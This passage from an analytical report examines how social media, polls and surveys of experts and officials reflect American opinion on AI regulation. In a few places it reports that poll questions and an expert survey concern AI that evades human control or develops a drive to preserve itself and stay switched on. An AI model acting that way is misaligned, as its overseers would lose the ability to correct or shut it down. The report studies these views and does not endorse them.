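The platform Pew studied has since changed its owner and name. But Oswald and colleagues (2025), in *The Tip of the Iceberg*, conclude from research on many platforms that, across time and cultures, a small minority of very active users write most political posts, while most users read and stay largely silent. They call this the production-consumption gap. Pew's exact percentages may not hold elsewhere, and the calculation above would give different answers for a platform where posting is more evenly spread.

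In polls of the wider public that Will Rinehart helped run at a research centre at Utah State University, 70% of people said they avoid political conversations online (Rinehart, 2024, *The Twitter Electorate Isn't the Real Electors*).

*Shifts in U.S. Social Media Use, 2020–2024* (Törnberg, 2025) used two large national election surveys to compare the votes of Twitter (later X) users with the same votes weighted by how often each user said they posted about politics. In 2020, Democrats led by about 45 percentage points in the weighted figures. By 2024, Republicans had a small lead, a swing of about 50 points, although slightly more of X's users still voted Democratic. The national popular vote moved by only about six points between those elections, so anyone who used political posts on X as an opinion poll would have greatly overestimated the shift in public opinion.

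Törnberg had to convert answers such as "multiple times per day" into rough numbers of posts, so his figures are approximate, though rounding is unlikely to explain a swing that size. He also found that people who felt much warmer towards one party than the other posted the most about politics. Political posting fell between 2020 and 2024, but this link grew stronger, especially on X, as casual posters went quiet and committed partisans kept posting.

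### What ranking promotes

Pew's 73% is based on all public posts, including those nobody read. What people see depends on ranking software, which on most big platforms favours posts that a user is likely to reply to, share or stop to look at.

Milli, Carroll and colleagues (2023), in *Engagement, User Satisfaction, and the Amplification of Divisive Content on Social Media*, tested the effect of Twitter's ranking on 806 American users in February 2023. For each person, they collected the first ten tweets the ranking had chosen and the ten latest tweets from accounts the person followed. Participants rated all of them, mixed in random order. People who follow angry accounts will see angry tweets under any system, so the researchers compared the two sets to measure what ranking added.

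The political tweets that the ranking chose expressed more anger than the recent ones, by 0.75 of a standard deviation. Social scientists usually call 0.2 a small difference and 0.8 a large one. Across all tweets, the ranked ones were also more partisan and more hostile to the other side, each by 0.24 of a standard deviation. Users didn't seem to want this, since they rated the ranked political tweets slightly lower than the recent ones when asked whether they wanted to see tweets like them. The participants were younger and more Democratic than Twitter users in general, so the exact differences may not hold for Twitter users overall.

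A longer experiment found that ranking also changes whose posts people see. In *The political effects of X's feed algorithm*, Gauthier, Hodler and colleagues (2026) randomly assigned American users of X to a ranked or a chronological feed and paid them to keep it for about seven weeks in the summer of 2023. In total, 4,965 people finished. News organisations supplied about 27% of the posts in chronological feeds but 11% in ranked ones, while the share from political activists rose from 22% to 27%. The average post had over 13,000 likes in a ranked feed, compared with under 3,000 in a chronological one.

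Ranking also changed some opinions, so a feed can influence public opinion as well as misrepresent it. People who switched from the chronological to the ranked feed became 4.7 percentage points more likely to prioritize issues Republicans care about, such as immigration and crime, than people who kept the chronological feed. Their party loyalties didn't measurably change. Switching the other way had no significant effect on political attitudes, perhaps because users kept following activists they had found through the ranked feed. But users had chosen their original feeds themselves, and people who had made the effort to choose a chronological one may react differently.

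The evidence suggests that algorithms are only partly to blame. An earlier experiment on Facebook and Instagram replaced ranked feeds with chronological ones during the 2020 election and found no detectable effect on political attitudes. Gauthier's team point out, however, that it tested only the effect of switching ranking off. Budak, Nyhan and colleagues (2024) argue in *Misunderstanding the harms of online misinformation* that commentators often exaggerate both how much harmful content the average person sees and how far algorithms are responsible. Platforms may also have more freedom to change how they rank posts than they suppose. *Reranking partisan animosity in algorithmic social media feeds alters affective polarization* (2024) describes an experiment that moved hostile political posts up or down people's feeds on X. This changed their feelings about the other party but had no significant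 effect on the usual measures of engagement.

### What readers infer

Readers could misjudge opinion even if everybody posted equally often and no software ranked the posts. Imagine a club of ten people. Two popular members are friends with all of the other eight, and those eight are also friends with one another in pairs, so each of them has three friends. Suppose that only the two popular members want to ban AI research. Each of the other eight finds that two of their three friends want a ban, which looks like a two-thirds majority even though only 20% of the club wants one.

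Now suppose that one of the pairs wants the ban instead, and the popular members don't. The other six ordinary members have no friends who want it, and the popular members hear it from only two of their eight friends. Support for the ban now looks rare, although it is as common as before.

A view that few people hold can seem common to many people because most of those they are connected to hold it. Lerman, Yan and Wu (2015) named this effect in *The Majority Illusion in Social Networks*. It is strongest when a few people have far more connections than the rest, hold the minority view, and connect mostly to people with few connections. In simulated networks of 10,000 people where only 5% held a view, 60% to 80% of people could find that most of the people they were connected to held it. In a real network of links between political blogs, when 20% of the blogs had a trait, as many as 60% to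 70% could be linked mainly to blogs that had it.

Those figures show how strong the illusion can become, not how strong it usually is. Lerman and colleagues gave some blogs an imaginary trait and moved it towards the better-connected ones, rather than measuring the bloggers' opinions. The illusion was weaker in a network of physicists who had written papers together, where well-connected people tended to work with each other. *Majority Illusions in Large Random Networks* (2026) examines how likely the illusion is as networks grow very large, which is hard to study directly because researchers have limited access to data. Conditions on X probably favour the illusion, because an account can have a million followers and follow hardly any of them back. Anyone who used the earlier map of X's AI experts to decide whom to follow would be choosing the people best placed to produce it.

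Readers also overestimate how many people write the posts they see. Lee, Neumann and colleagues (2025), in *Americans overestimate how many social media users post harmful content*, ran three studies with 1,090 Americans. They explained to participants how other researchers had identified severely toxic comments on Reddit, then asked what share of active accounts had posted at least one in 18 months. The average guess across the studies was about 41%, but the real figure was 3.1%. In the first study, participants also guessed that 47% of Facebook users had shared false news, compared with 8.5% in the research they had read about.

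Participants were much better at judging how much the toxic accounts wrote than how many such accounts there were. In the first study, they guessed that these accounts wrote 38% of everything on Reddit, when the true figure was 33%. Lee and colleagues suggest that people notice roughly how much toxic content there is but attribute it to too many authors. That may be right, but the 33% includes harmless comments by the same accounts, so the close guess doesn't show how much toxic content people noticed.

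Confusion about the word "toxic" doesn't explain the overestimate. In the second study, participants sorted 20 real comments into toxic and non-toxic and mostly agreed with the software, yet all but eight of the 185 overestimated the number of toxic accounts. But the size of the error depends on the cut-off. The 3.1% figure is based on comments that the software predicted nine in ten people would find severely toxic. If the cut-off is lowered to half of people, the true figure rises to 33%, and the average guess is only about eight points too high. People also tend to overestimate small groups of every kind, so social media may not cause all of the error.

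In the third study, 611 people read either the correct figures about Reddit users, along with related findings, or a short history of Reddit. Those who read the figures felt better, saw less moral decline in the country, and had a more accurate idea of how few Americans want harmful content to spread. But they were no less cynical about people in general and no more trusting. The study doesn't show how long the improvements lasted.

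Journalists and officials, like other readers, can mistake social media activity for public opinion. Ross, Chadwick and Vaccari (2021) argue that likes, shares and comments are only weakly linked to public opinion, but that journalists who use them in their reporting can still affect how audiences see politics. Rinehart gives the example of the US Food and Drug Administration, which warned in September 2022 about a trend for cooking chicken in NyQuil, a cold medicine. TikTok had recorded five searches for it the day before. Within a week of the warning, there were about 7,000.

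### What these studies leave open

Most of this research concerns party politics or toxicity, and none of it counts posts about AI. Pew's definition of a political tweet would have excluded a post about extinction or job losses unless it mentioned a politician, a party, an institution or something like voting. Opinion on AI also divides less neatly by party than opinion on Trump. The gap between what people post and what people read very likely exists for AI too, but its size is unknown, and so is whether it makes any particular view look more or less common than it is.

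A skewed sample can still be useful. Lerman and colleagues describe how researchers use the fact that most people have fewer friends than their friends do. Monitoring the friends of randomly chosen people is a better way to detect an epidemic early than monitoring the people themselves, because the friends tend to have more contacts and catch the disease sooner. Well-connected users may likewise run into a new AI scam, or start worrying about one, before it shows up in a national survey. Pollsters who learn of the worry this way can then ask how many people share it.

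People whose views don't represent the public's can still influence politics. Pew found that 57% of the prolific political tweeters had contacted an elected official in the previous year, compared with 14% of users who tweeted but avoided politics. Their posts are a poor guide to what voters think, but may fairly represent the messages legislators receive.

People who never post also help determine what others see. In 2023 Twitter's software tried to predict, among other things, whether a user would spend at least two minutes on a tweet. Stanford HAI's *Your For You Algorithm Disagrees with You*, which describes newer research on X, lists reading time among the signals that the feed uses, although replies carry particular weight. The software can't easily detect why someone stopped to read. A man who reads a long thread about AI wiping out humanity because he finds it ridiculous may help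 it reach more people, just as a frightened believer would.

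## What does the public want from AI policy, and how much does it care?

Pollsters can question people who would never post about AI, so a good poll is a better guide to public opinion than any social media feed. Polls measure several things that are easy to confuse. Direction is the side people take, such as wanting more regulation or less. Strength is how firmly they hold that view. Salience is how important they consider the issue compared with others. A voter may firmly support strict AI rules but choose a candidate based only on food prices.

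In 2026 most Americans wanted more regulation of AI, but few ranked it near the top of their priorities. This may not be true in Britain or the European Union, where the rules are different.

### Most Americans want more regulation

The Annenberg Public Policy Center's *Artificial Intelligence* (2026) reports the results of two surveys. The centre, part of the University of Pennsylvania, surveyed 1,330 adults between 17 February and 20 March and 1,320 between 16 June and 19 July, and 1,241 people took part both times. Respondents belong to a panel recruited by random sampling, unlike the volunteers in many online polls, and the margin of error is about 3.5 percentage points either way. Both surveys asked whether the government had done too little, too much or about the right amount to regulate AI, and whether respondents would support or oppose new data centres in their area.

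| | Too little regulation, Feb–Mar | Too little regulation, Jun–Jul | Oppose local data centres, Feb–Mar | Oppose local data centres, Jun–Jul |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All adults | 65% | 68% | 49% | 61% |
| Democrats | 77% | 80% | 57% | 69% |
| Independents | 61% | 61% | 51% | 53% |
| Republicans | 53% | 58% | 39% | 54% |

Only 8% said "too much" in each wave. The rise in "too little" could easily be chance, since the 95% confidence interval for the change runs from a fall of about two points to a rise of about seven. Among people who answered both times, the rise was slightly larger but still just short of statistical significance. The rise of almost 12 points in opposition to data centres is far too big to be chance. The share expecting AI to be bad for the country didn't measurably change, going from 42% to 39%, so growing pessimism about AI in general doesn't explain the increased opposition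 to data centres.

The figures for independents are the least reliable in the table. Annenberg counts people who lean towards a party as members of it, which leaves only about 160 independents, with a margin of error of roughly ten points. Annenberg Public Policy Center's *Many Americans Pessimistic about AI's Impact*, the press release on the first wave, reports that 72% of independents said "too little", not 61%. The full tables are probably the more reliable source, but either figure is a majority.

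Many people who like or use AI also want more regulation. Among the small group who expected AI to have a very positive effect on the country, 43% still thought the government had done too little, and 53% thought it had done about the right amount. Heavy users of AI were only a little less likely than people who never used it to say "too little" (63% against 71% in the summer).

Annenberg's question is valuable because it mentions no danger, company or policy that could push people towards an answer. But people have to decide for themselves which government they are judging and what they think it has done so far. Someone who has never heard of any AI law may say "too little" for that reason alone.

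A Fox News poll from May 2026 comes closer to measuring how strongly voters feel about AI policy. *Voters see AI regulation as urgent, rank safeguards ahead of innovation* (Balara, 2026) reports that a Democratic and a Republican polling firm jointly surveyed 1,002 registered voters, mostly by telephone. When asked how urgent it was for the federal government to address AI regulation, 40% said extremely urgent and 37% said very urgent. When asked what regulation should put first, 80% chose protecting the public, including 83% of Democrats and 77% of Republicans, while 19% chose promoting innovation.

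However, voters can call a dozen issues urgent in one interview. The data-centre question is a better sign of strong feeling because people could choose a milder answer on the same side. In Annenberg's summer wave, 44% of adults strongly opposed new centres in their area and 16% somewhat opposed them. Only 5% were strongly in favour.

### How the question shapes the answer

The most lopsided poll results come from a group with a stake in them, the AI Policy Institute, which advocates regulation of advanced AI. For *The AI Safety Majority* (2026), it polled 1,007 likely voters on 10 and 11 June. Most of its main questions were forced choices between two policies. Voters preferred mandatory safety and security standards to no regulation by 78% to 8%, and to a ban on systems more powerful than today's by 66% to 21%.

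The options were not equally attractive. The standards were meant to deal with extreme risks, and the question gave two examples, AI that creates bioweapons and AI that evades human control. The no-regulation option left all responsibility with users. Hardly anyone in the policy argument defends that position, and even the Tech Right's investors want a federal law, if only to override the states. The lead shrank when the alternative was closer to what companies ask for. Respondents preferred required review to voluntary review by 65% to 22%, and government-led standards to company-led ones by 62% to 24%. These results are more informative than the 78% to 8% result, and the majorities are still large.

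In a forced choice, a policy's apparent popularity also depends on the alternatives. When the AI Policy Institute removed standards as an option and offered only a temporary ban or no regulation, 63% chose the ban, 17% chose no regulation, and 20% chose neither. An activist could therefore cite real answers from the survey to say that most voters would ban more powerful AI, and an opponent could cite others to say that only a fifth would.

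The same thing happened with data centres. When asked to choose between banning a local data centre and allowing one with no AI-specific rules, 57% chose the ban. When the alternative was a data centre with safeguards, support for the identically worded ban fell to 38%, and 47% preferred to let the data centre be built.

For some questions, the institute asked people to agree or disagree with a single statement. This format tends to inflate support, because some people agree with almost any reasonable-sounding statement. It probably raised the share who wanted a guaranteed off switch for the most powerful systems (86%), although a majority against an off switch seems unlikely under any wording.

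The gap between the parties depends on wording too. On the institute's main safety questions, Democrats and Republicans were two to six points apart. In Annenberg's first wave, they were 24 points apart on whether the government had done too little. Annenberg also asked whether Kamala Harris would have handled various issues better than Donald Trump. On AI regulation, 73% of Democrats and 8% of Republicans thought so, and that 65-point gap was the smallest for any issue the centre tested. People from both parties seem to want similar safeguards, but Republicans may be reluctant to say that a government run by their own party has done too little, and when a question mentions Trump, people's answers reflect their opinion of him more than their views on AI.

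Polls conflict on whether younger or older people worry more about AI. In the AI Policy Institute's poll, 73% of voters aged 65 and over were more concerned than excited about AI, compared with 41% of those under 35. In Fox's poll, older voters were also more likely to call regulation urgent. But in Annenberg's summer wave, 47% of people under 30 expected AI to be bad for the country, compared with 30% of those 65 and over, and the young were the most opposed to data centres. Annenberg surveyed all adults rather than voters, and its youngest group had only 213 people, but that is unlikely to explain the reversal. The polls also asked different questions, which may explain much of the reversal, since a person can be excited by a technology and still expect it to do harm.

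Wording can also produce very different results for the same firm. In early 2026, Blue Rose Research, which tests political messages for their effect on support for Democrats, asked Americans about AI's long-term effect on society as a whole. *AI Is Colliding With America's Affordability Crisis* reports that 18% were optimistic and 39% pessimistic. But when the firm asked about "the future development" of AI, 44% were optimistic and 41% pessimistic.

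A poll's sponsor can get a convenient number without falsifying anything, by choosing which questions to ask and which answers to publicise. The best protection is to compare polls whose sponsors want different things. A university centre, a conservative broadcaster and a group that campaigns for regulation all found a large majority for stricter oversight, so there is little doubt that this majority exists. Its size is less certain, since support ranged from 59% to 78% across the AI Policy Institute's eight questions about federal oversight.

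### Low on the list, yet a factor in most votes

AI ranked 29th out of 39 issues by importance in Blue Rose's early 2026 ranking, although it had risen more in the previous year than any other issue. *Chatbot Curious, Data Center Skeptical* (Boudreau 2026), written for the progressive polling project Navigator Research, reports that 16% of Americans named AI as a priority for the president and Congress in September, up from 7% in December. By comparison, 60% named inflation and the cost of living, and 44% named jobs and the economy.

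AI did even worse when people could name only one issue. According to Reason's *It was a data center election after all* (2026), 3% of voters in an NBC News poll that October called AI data centres the most important issue facing the country. After the November midterms, the Republican polling firm Cygnal asked people what had driven their votes. AI came last, at 1%, according to remarks by Cygnal's chief executive reported in *AI barely drove votes. Voters still wanted a crackdown* (Mills, 2026).

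Yet Gage notes that 56% of voters in NBC's exit poll called AI and data centres a crucial or major factor in their vote for Congress. CBS News' *Data centers were not winners in the 2026 elections* (2026) also describes data centres as a major factor for over half of voters. Both networks reported 76% opposition to local data centres, so they may have used the same interviews.

These results are compatible, since AI can be a major factor for most voters and the main reason for almost none of them. Voters asked for the one thing that decided their vote have to leave out everything else, while voters asked about AI can call it a major factor and then say the same about other issues. *Data Center Doldrums* (Lundry, 2026) gives the NBC exit poll's figures for other issues: 90% of voters called government corruption a crucial or major factor, 89% the cost of living, 74% the war in Iran and 73%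 immigration enforcement. Added to the 56% for AI and data centres, those figures mean that the average voter gave nearly four of these five issues that status.

The 56% also combines the 23% of voters who said "crucial" with the 33% who said "major". In the AP Voter Poll, about a quarter called AI data centres crucial, close to NBC's 23%.

Prompting also raises the number by itself. Lundry describes an experiment by the pollster TrueDot.ai, in a survey of 1,952 registered voters that OpenAI paid for. TrueDot asked a random half of the sample how much candidates' positions on data centres had influenced their vote, and 57% said a lot or some. It first asked the other half whether those positions had influenced their vote at all, and asked how much only if they said yes. In that half, 33% said that data centres had influenced their vote. When a pollster asks how much something mattered, many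 people will say that it did, perhaps because saying "not at all" makes them sound uninformed.

OpenAI would probably prefer voters not to care much about data centres, but its funding doesn't easily explain the gap, because it paid for both halves of the survey. The survey also found that 3% called data centres the most important issue in their vote, which matches the NBC poll. If NBC had also asked its question in two steps, its 56% figure would probably have been a good deal lower.

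Rankings are biased the other way and can understate concern about AI. Someone who fears that AI will take their job may choose "jobs" from a list, and someone who blames a data centre for their electricity bill may choose "the cost of living". Neither answer would count as concern about AI. Reason makes this point about electricity prices, and adds that 3% was a marked rise from 2024, when hardly anyone would have named data centres. Both points are fair, but they don't justify Reason's headline. The figures better fit Lundry's description of an election about affordability, in which data centres were the part voters could see.

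Voters can care what politicians do about AI even when the issue has low salience. Cygnal's respondents had not based their votes on AI, but when asked which industries Democrats should crack down on after the election, they put AI companies and data centres alongside health insurers and drug companies.

### Jobs, data centres and extinction

People worry more about AI's effect on work in general than about losing their own jobs. In Blue Rose's surveys, 79% were concerned that the government had no plan to protect workers displaced by AI, and 77% that whole industries would disappear faster than new ones could replace them. Fewer, 56%, were concerned that they or a relative would lose a job to AI within a year. Annenberg found less personal worry in its first wave, when 41% of employed people were somewhat or very worried about losing their job or working fewer hours because of AI.

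Blue Rose's 56% is somewhat suspect. In the same set of questions, only 52% were concerned that they or a relative would lose a job in the next year for any reason. Losing a job to AI is one way of losing a job, so the figure for AI should be smaller. Mentioning AI evidently raised people's concern about job loss.

More people expected AI to harm privacy and children's online safety than employment. In Annenberg's summer wave, 69% thought AI would be bad for privacy and data security over the next ten years, 61% for children's safety online and 58% for employment. These figures don't show which harms people would most want a law to address, but they do suggest that a campaign about children or privacy would find a large audience.

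Concern about data centres has grown fastest. Navigator found that 32% of Americans opposed building one in their community in December 2025, rising to 58% by September 2026. Their biggest worry was energy use and higher utility bills (44%), followed by scarce water (38%). Many people also think they have no say. In TrueDot's survey, 28% said their vote was affected by politicians not listening, compared with 23% who cited the data centres themselves. Environmental concern also plays a part. *One issue where Republicans and Democrats are unified before the midterms* (Ramakrishnan and Sanders, 2026) reports that 53% of Americans were extremely or very concerned about AI's effects on the environment, up from 41% a year earlier, and that Democrats accounted for much of the increase.

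People are more likely to oppose data centres close to home. Lundry cites a Stockton University poll in which New Jersey voters split 40% to 40% on data centres nationally, but 52% opposed them in New Jersey and 65% in their own town. People who object to a data centre near their home may have no view on how governments should regulate AI models.

For the same reason, the AI Policy Institute goes too far when it concludes that voters oppose only data centres without rules. The safeguards in its question covered safety, security, transparency, extreme risks and protection for workers, but not electricity bills or water, the worries people name most often. Some respondents may have assumed that a data centre with safeguards would be better to live near.

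Extinction is prominent in insiders' arguments about AI, but much less so in the public's stated worries. When Blue Rose asked what would happen if AI became more intelligent than humans, 69% said it would be mostly harmful to people and 17% mostly beneficial. In the AI Policy Institute's poll, 82% agreed that companies should not build AI smarter than humans until they could show that it can be controlled. But people who expect harm may be thinking of anything from mass unemployment to human extinction. These answers show that few people object to the safety community's proposals when a pollster describes them, but not that people want regulation because they fear extinction. Voters asked to name their own worries about AI might never mention it.

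People who are concerned about advanced AI don't always want its development stopped. Political Wire's *Trump AI Data Center Push Faces Voter Backlash* (2026) quotes a CNBC report that nearly 55% of supporters of Trump's MAGA movement wanted companies to keep developing advanced AI while Congress worked on regulation, and 27% wanted a pause. Only 29% of them would support a data centre within ten miles of their home.

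### Trade-offs that people haven't considered

Most poll questions about AI regulation describe a benefit but not what people would have to give up for it, so the answers don't show whether people would accept the tradeoff. Fox's respondents put protecting the public ahead of promoting innovation, but nobody told them which innovations they might have to give up. In Annenberg's first wave, 57% expected AI to be good for medical research, the only one of 13 areas where optimists outnumbered pessimists. If a mandatory safety test delayed a cancer drug by a year, many people who want more regulation would also want the drug. Polling shows that 65% think the government has done too little, but a legislator can't learn from that figure how long they would be willing to wait.

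Blue Rose asked respondents to make a trade-off between helping workers who lose their jobs to AI, even if that limits technology companies' profits, and helping those companies outcompete the rest of the world, even if that eliminates American jobs. They favored helping workers by 58% to 20%, with 22% unsure. But the only stated downside of helping workers was limits on technology companies' profits. The result would have been more informative if helping workers had also meant higher taxes or more expensive services for respondents.

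Many people oppose data centres while using what they provide. In Navigator's September survey, 55% of Americans said they used AI tools at least once a week. Cygnal's chief executive recalled telling focus groups that data centres also support services such as Netflix and satellite navigation. Participants replied that those services already worked fine and asked why more data centres were needed. That response is reasonable if AI stays as it is, but it would be harder to defend if companies responded to a shortage of computing power by raising prices or limiting use. These polls do not measure how many opponents would change their minds in that case.

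Opinion is also less settled on who should regulate AI than on whether anyone should. In Annenberg's first wave, 52% wanted the federal government to take the lead, 15% wanted the states to, and 33% weren't sure. Supporters of preemption could cite the 52%, while opponents could cite the AI Policy Institute's poll, in which only 16% wanted to stop states from regulating AI. In that poll, half would let states legislate until there is a federal law, and another 20% would let them do so permanently. The two results are compatible, because a person can want Congress to lead and still want the states to act until it does.

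Polls are least informative about the details that lawmakers dispute. In New York, the legislature and the governor bargained over the RAISE Act's reporting deadlines and which developers it should cover. A voter's preference for "mandatory standards" over "no regulation" doesn't show which side they would take on either issue.

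## How do the views of experts and officials differ from the public's?

Legislators, their aides and the experts who advise them have to settle the details that polls leave open. Surveys of AI experts, local officials and congressional aides give little support to the idea that such people want few restrictions on AI while the public wants it controlled, although most of these surveys are smaller and less rigorous than the polls of the public. Commentators often assume this divide when they group these people with technology executives as "elites".

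### AI experts are hopeful, but most want more regulation

The best comparison between experts and the public dates from 2024, when Pew Research Center put many of the same questions to 5,410 US adults and 1,013 AI experts (McClain, Kennedy and colleagues, 2025, *How the U.S. Public and AI Experts View Artificial Intelligence*). Nobody keeps a register of AI experts, so the researchers listed everyone who had spoken or published at 21 conferences in 2023 and 2024, ranging from NeurIPS, a leading machine-learning meeting, to trade shows and events on fairness and ethics. According to Pew's *Methodology*, the list included 8,377 people who seemed to live in the United States, and Pew found email addresses for 7,933 of them. Very few people replied at first, so Pew rewrote the invitation and added a $25 gift card, and about 13% eventually took part.

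Pew Research Center can weight its sample of the public to match the population, but it has no reliable figures on AI experts to weight by. In *Why and how we compared the public's views of artificial intelligence*, Pew researcher Brian Kennedy acknowledges that the experts' survey answers represent only those who responded.

Those experts were far more hopeful than the public. Overall, 56% expected AI to have a positive effect on the country over the next 20 years, compared with 17% of adults. Pew Research Center's *Public and expert predictions for AI's next 20 years* breaks this down by area:

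| Expect a positive effect on | Experts | Public |
|---|---|---|
| Medical care | 84% | 44% |
| How people do their jobs | 73% | 23% |
| The economy | 69% | 21% |
| School education | 61% | 24% |
| Arts and entertainment | 48% | 20% |
| News | 18% | 10% |
| Elections | 11% | 9% |

Experts were also less worried about unemployment. Only 39% of them expected AI to reduce the number of jobs, against 64% of the public. But when Pew asked about particular occupations, experts were sometimes more pessimistic. The same share of both groups (73%) expected fewer cashiers, but 62% of experts and only 33% of the public expected fewer truck drivers, and experts were also more likely to expect fewer jobs for lawyers. Much of the disagreement over truck drivers is probably about the technology, since 51% of experts but only 19% of the public thought AI would be better than humans at driving people around.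 Experts can expect drivers to lose their jobs without expecting total employment to fall, if they think other work will appear.

About three-quarters of the experts also expected AI to benefit them personally, compared with a quarter of the public. Some of the experts' optimism may come from knowing the technology and some from making a living from it, but a survey like this can't separate the two.

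The experts' overall figure also depends on who was surveyed. In this sample, 63% of the men but only 36% of the women expected AI to have a positive effect on the country. The overall figure was 56%, so roughly three-quarters of the respondents must have been men. A sample split evenly between men and women with the same opinions would have given about 50%, still nearly three times the public's figure.

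Experts and the public hold almost the same views on regulation. In *Views of risks, opportunities and regulation of AI*, McClain, Kennedy and colleagues (2025) asked whether people worried more that the US government would go too far in regulating AI or not far enough. Among experts, 56% worried more that it would not go far enough, as did about six in ten adults. Another 21% of experts weren't sure, so at most about 23% can have worried mainly about overregulation. People can be optimistic about AI and still want rules, just as many doctors welcome new drugs but strongly oppose letting companies sell them untested.

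Most people in both groups also had little or no confidence in the government's ability to regulate AI effectively (53% of experts and 62% of the public). The figures for companies' ability to develop it responsibly were similar, though 60% of experts at universities lacked confidence in companies, compared with 39% of experts who worked in business.

Experts and the public shared some worries, too. In both groups, 55% were highly concerned about biased decisions by AI, and about two-thirds or more were highly concerned about people getting inaccurate information from it. But the public was much more worried than experts about people losing touch with one another. Eileen Yam, who directs Pew's research on science and society, told the podcaster Robert Wiblin about a teacher's fear that children would stop developing their own curiosity and critical thinking. Wiblin, who considers himself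 an AI insider, said he more or less shared such concerns but wouldn't put them at the top of his list, and doubted that many people in the industry would.

These figures are getting old for such a fast-moving field. Rossi (2026) notes in *When experts and the public see AI differently* that Stanford's AI Index, an annual collection of data about the field, still relied on Pew's 2024 surveys for this comparison in its 2026 edition. Pew Research Center (2026) surveyed Americans about AI again in June 2026, but only the general public. The experts' forecasts about jobs and driving may have changed a good deal since 2024, and so may their views on regulation, which they gave before Donald Trump returned to office.

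### Why experts disagree about catastrophe

Pew asked experts broadly whether AI would cause major harm to humans in the next 20 years, and 20% thought it extremely or very likely, while 46% thought it unlikely. In *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?*, Field (2025) tried to find out what separates the worried experts from the rest. He surveyed 111 people with graduate training or professional experience in machine learning, asking how well they knew certain ideas from AI safety research and whether they agreed with nine statements about advanced AI.

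Respondents' answers tended to fall into two patterns. Some regarded future AI as a controllable tool. They thought that it would have no goals of its own, that people could always turn it off, and that talk of catastrophe was overstated. Others expected advanced systems to develop a drive to preserve themselves and thought technical researchers should be concerned about catastrophic risks.

People who knew the safety research were less likely to see AI as a tool. Field asked about terms such as "scalable oversight", meaning ways to supervise AI systems that are more capable than their supervisors. Among respondents who knew the term well or fairly well, 15% agreed that "we can always just turn off our AIs if they behave badly", compared with 41% of those who knew it less well. Field also asked about "instrumental convergence", the idea that AI systems with very different goals would tend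 to share some subgoals, such as staying switched on. People who knew that term were less likely to think future AIs would be tools without goals (29% versus 41%).

Most respondents didn't know these terms well. In Field's results, 21% knew instrumental convergence well or fairly well, and 63% had never heard of it or had heard only the name. His abstract mistakenly gives 21% as the share who had heard of it at all.

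Field suggests that some scepticism about AI risk comes from unfamiliarity with the research rather than from disagreement with it. He may be right, but the correlation between knowing about instrumental convergence and thinking catastrophic risks overstated was only −0.23, so one accounts for about 5% of the variation in the other. The correlation could also arise because people who are already worried have more reason to read about safety. Field also had respondents read a short text, either one of three warnings about technology or a neutral news article, and their opinions barely changed. This isn't strong evidence against his suggestion, because only 87 people got past the reading, about 22 per text, and a single excerpt can't make someone familiar with a body of research.

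The sample is the bigger problem. Field emailed 1,090 people, mostly people who had published at NeurIPS, and about 10% replied. People with strong opinions about AI safety, for or against, may have been more willing to answer. The safety researchers made up only 9% of the sample and came mostly from one fellowship in Cambridge, which also funded the survey. There may have been only seven of them, since the average answers Field reports for them are all multiples of one-seventh. The survey is useful for identifying kinds of disagreement among AI experts, but not for estimating what share of them holds each view.

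Even this small group did not split neatly into "doomers" and "accelerationists." While 77% agreed that technical researchers should be concerned about catastrophic risks, 43% agreed that such risks are generally overstated. Unless different people skipped the two questions, at least a fifth of respondents agreed with both statements.

A much larger survey supports a similar point. In *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI*, Grace and colleagues (2024) asked researchers for probabilities, and by Field's account roughly 40% gave a catastrophic outcome more than a 10% chance. This is compatible with Pew's result, though it sounds far more alarming. A researcher who puts the chance of catastrophe at 15% would belong to Grace's 40% and could truthfully have told Pew that major harm was unlikely. She might also want strict regulation, because 15% is a far higher risk of disaster than most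 people would accept when boarding a plane.

### Local officials before the current fight

In some of the earliest surveys of officials, Hatz and colleagues questioned local US policymakers in 2022 and again in 2023, after ChatGPT had made AI a common topic (*Local US officials' views on the impacts and governance of AI*, 2025). Overall, 64% agreed that the government should regulate AI, 16% disagreed, and most of the others didn't know.

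The officials were most likely to support stricter data privacy rules (80%), followed by retraining for people whose jobs are at risk (76%) and rules to ensure that AI systems are safe, robust and fair (72%). Smaller majorities wanted stronger antitrust policy, stricter requirements for AI in judicial decisions, and audits for bias in hiring software. But 58% opposed a universal basic income, a regular payment to everybody regardless of need. More officials opposed than supported a ban on police use of facial recognition, although many in the AI ethics community have campaigned for one. This may be partly because local governments run most American police forces.

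Democrats backed regulation more strongly and consistently than Republicans in these surveys, though Republican support grew into a majority between 2022 and 2023. The difference between the two parties' changes wasn't statistically significant, so the shift may have had little to do with party, and it isn't good evidence that ChatGPT changed Republicans' views in particular.

Early AI policymaking looked bipartisan. *How new issues become polarized* (2025) examines whether it will stay that way, using a survey of 129 state legislators and case studies of laws in Idaho, Colorado and Illinois. The legislators came from 44 states, but they are fewer than 2% of the country's roughly 7,400. The survey and case studies predate the fights over data centres and Trump's order against state AI laws.

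### Congressional aides and members of parliament

National legislators rarely answer surveys, so researchers and journalists often question their staff instead. The most detailed recent results on AI come from Capitol Pulse, a survey of congressional aides. *Congressional Aides Nearly Unanimous Feds Should Regulate AI*, published on HillFaith, a Christian website for people who work in Congress, reports that 86% of respondents would look to government before private industry to regulate AI. The share was 96% among aides to Democrats and 77% among aides to Republicans.

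The 86% is the average of the two parties' figures, which assumes that each party supplied half of the respondents. The split probably wasn't even, because HillFaith also reports 88% for aides over 30 and 94% for younger ones, and an overall result can't be lower than both. If everyone gave an age and a party, the true total was at least 88% and Democrats made up at least 58% of the sample. HillFaith doesn't give the number of respondents. The party figures are therefore rough, but they are more useful than the 86%.

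Aides were much less united on who in government should regulate AI. In HillFaith's *Most Congressional Aides Want Fed/State Mix of AI Regs*, 57% favoured a "reasonable combination" of federal and state regulation and 37% wanted federal regulation only, with almost no difference between the parties. The Institute for Family Studies' *New Survey Reveals Majority of Congressional Aides Favor Federal-State Hybrid* (2026) presented this as support for a decentralised approach. That overstates the result, because few people would object to a combination described as reasonable, and the phrase covers both a strong federal law with a few gaps for states to fill and a weak one that leaves most regulation to them.

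Aides who want AI companies regulated don't necessarily want the government to own stakes in them. HillFaith's *Dem Aides Lead Opposition to Govt. AI Equity Stakes* reports that 63% opposed such stakes.

Punchbowl News' *Lawmakers want Congress to lead on AI regulation* reports the views of senior congressional aides, although its headline refers to lawmakers. Aides should know their bosses' positions better than most outsiders do, but some may have given their own views instead. Aides who want a law also may not expect Congress to pass it. In an earlier Punchbowl News survey, probably from 2024, only 13% of senior aides thought Congress was likely to pass AI regulation that year, while 82% expected it to renew the law that funds the federal aviation regulator.

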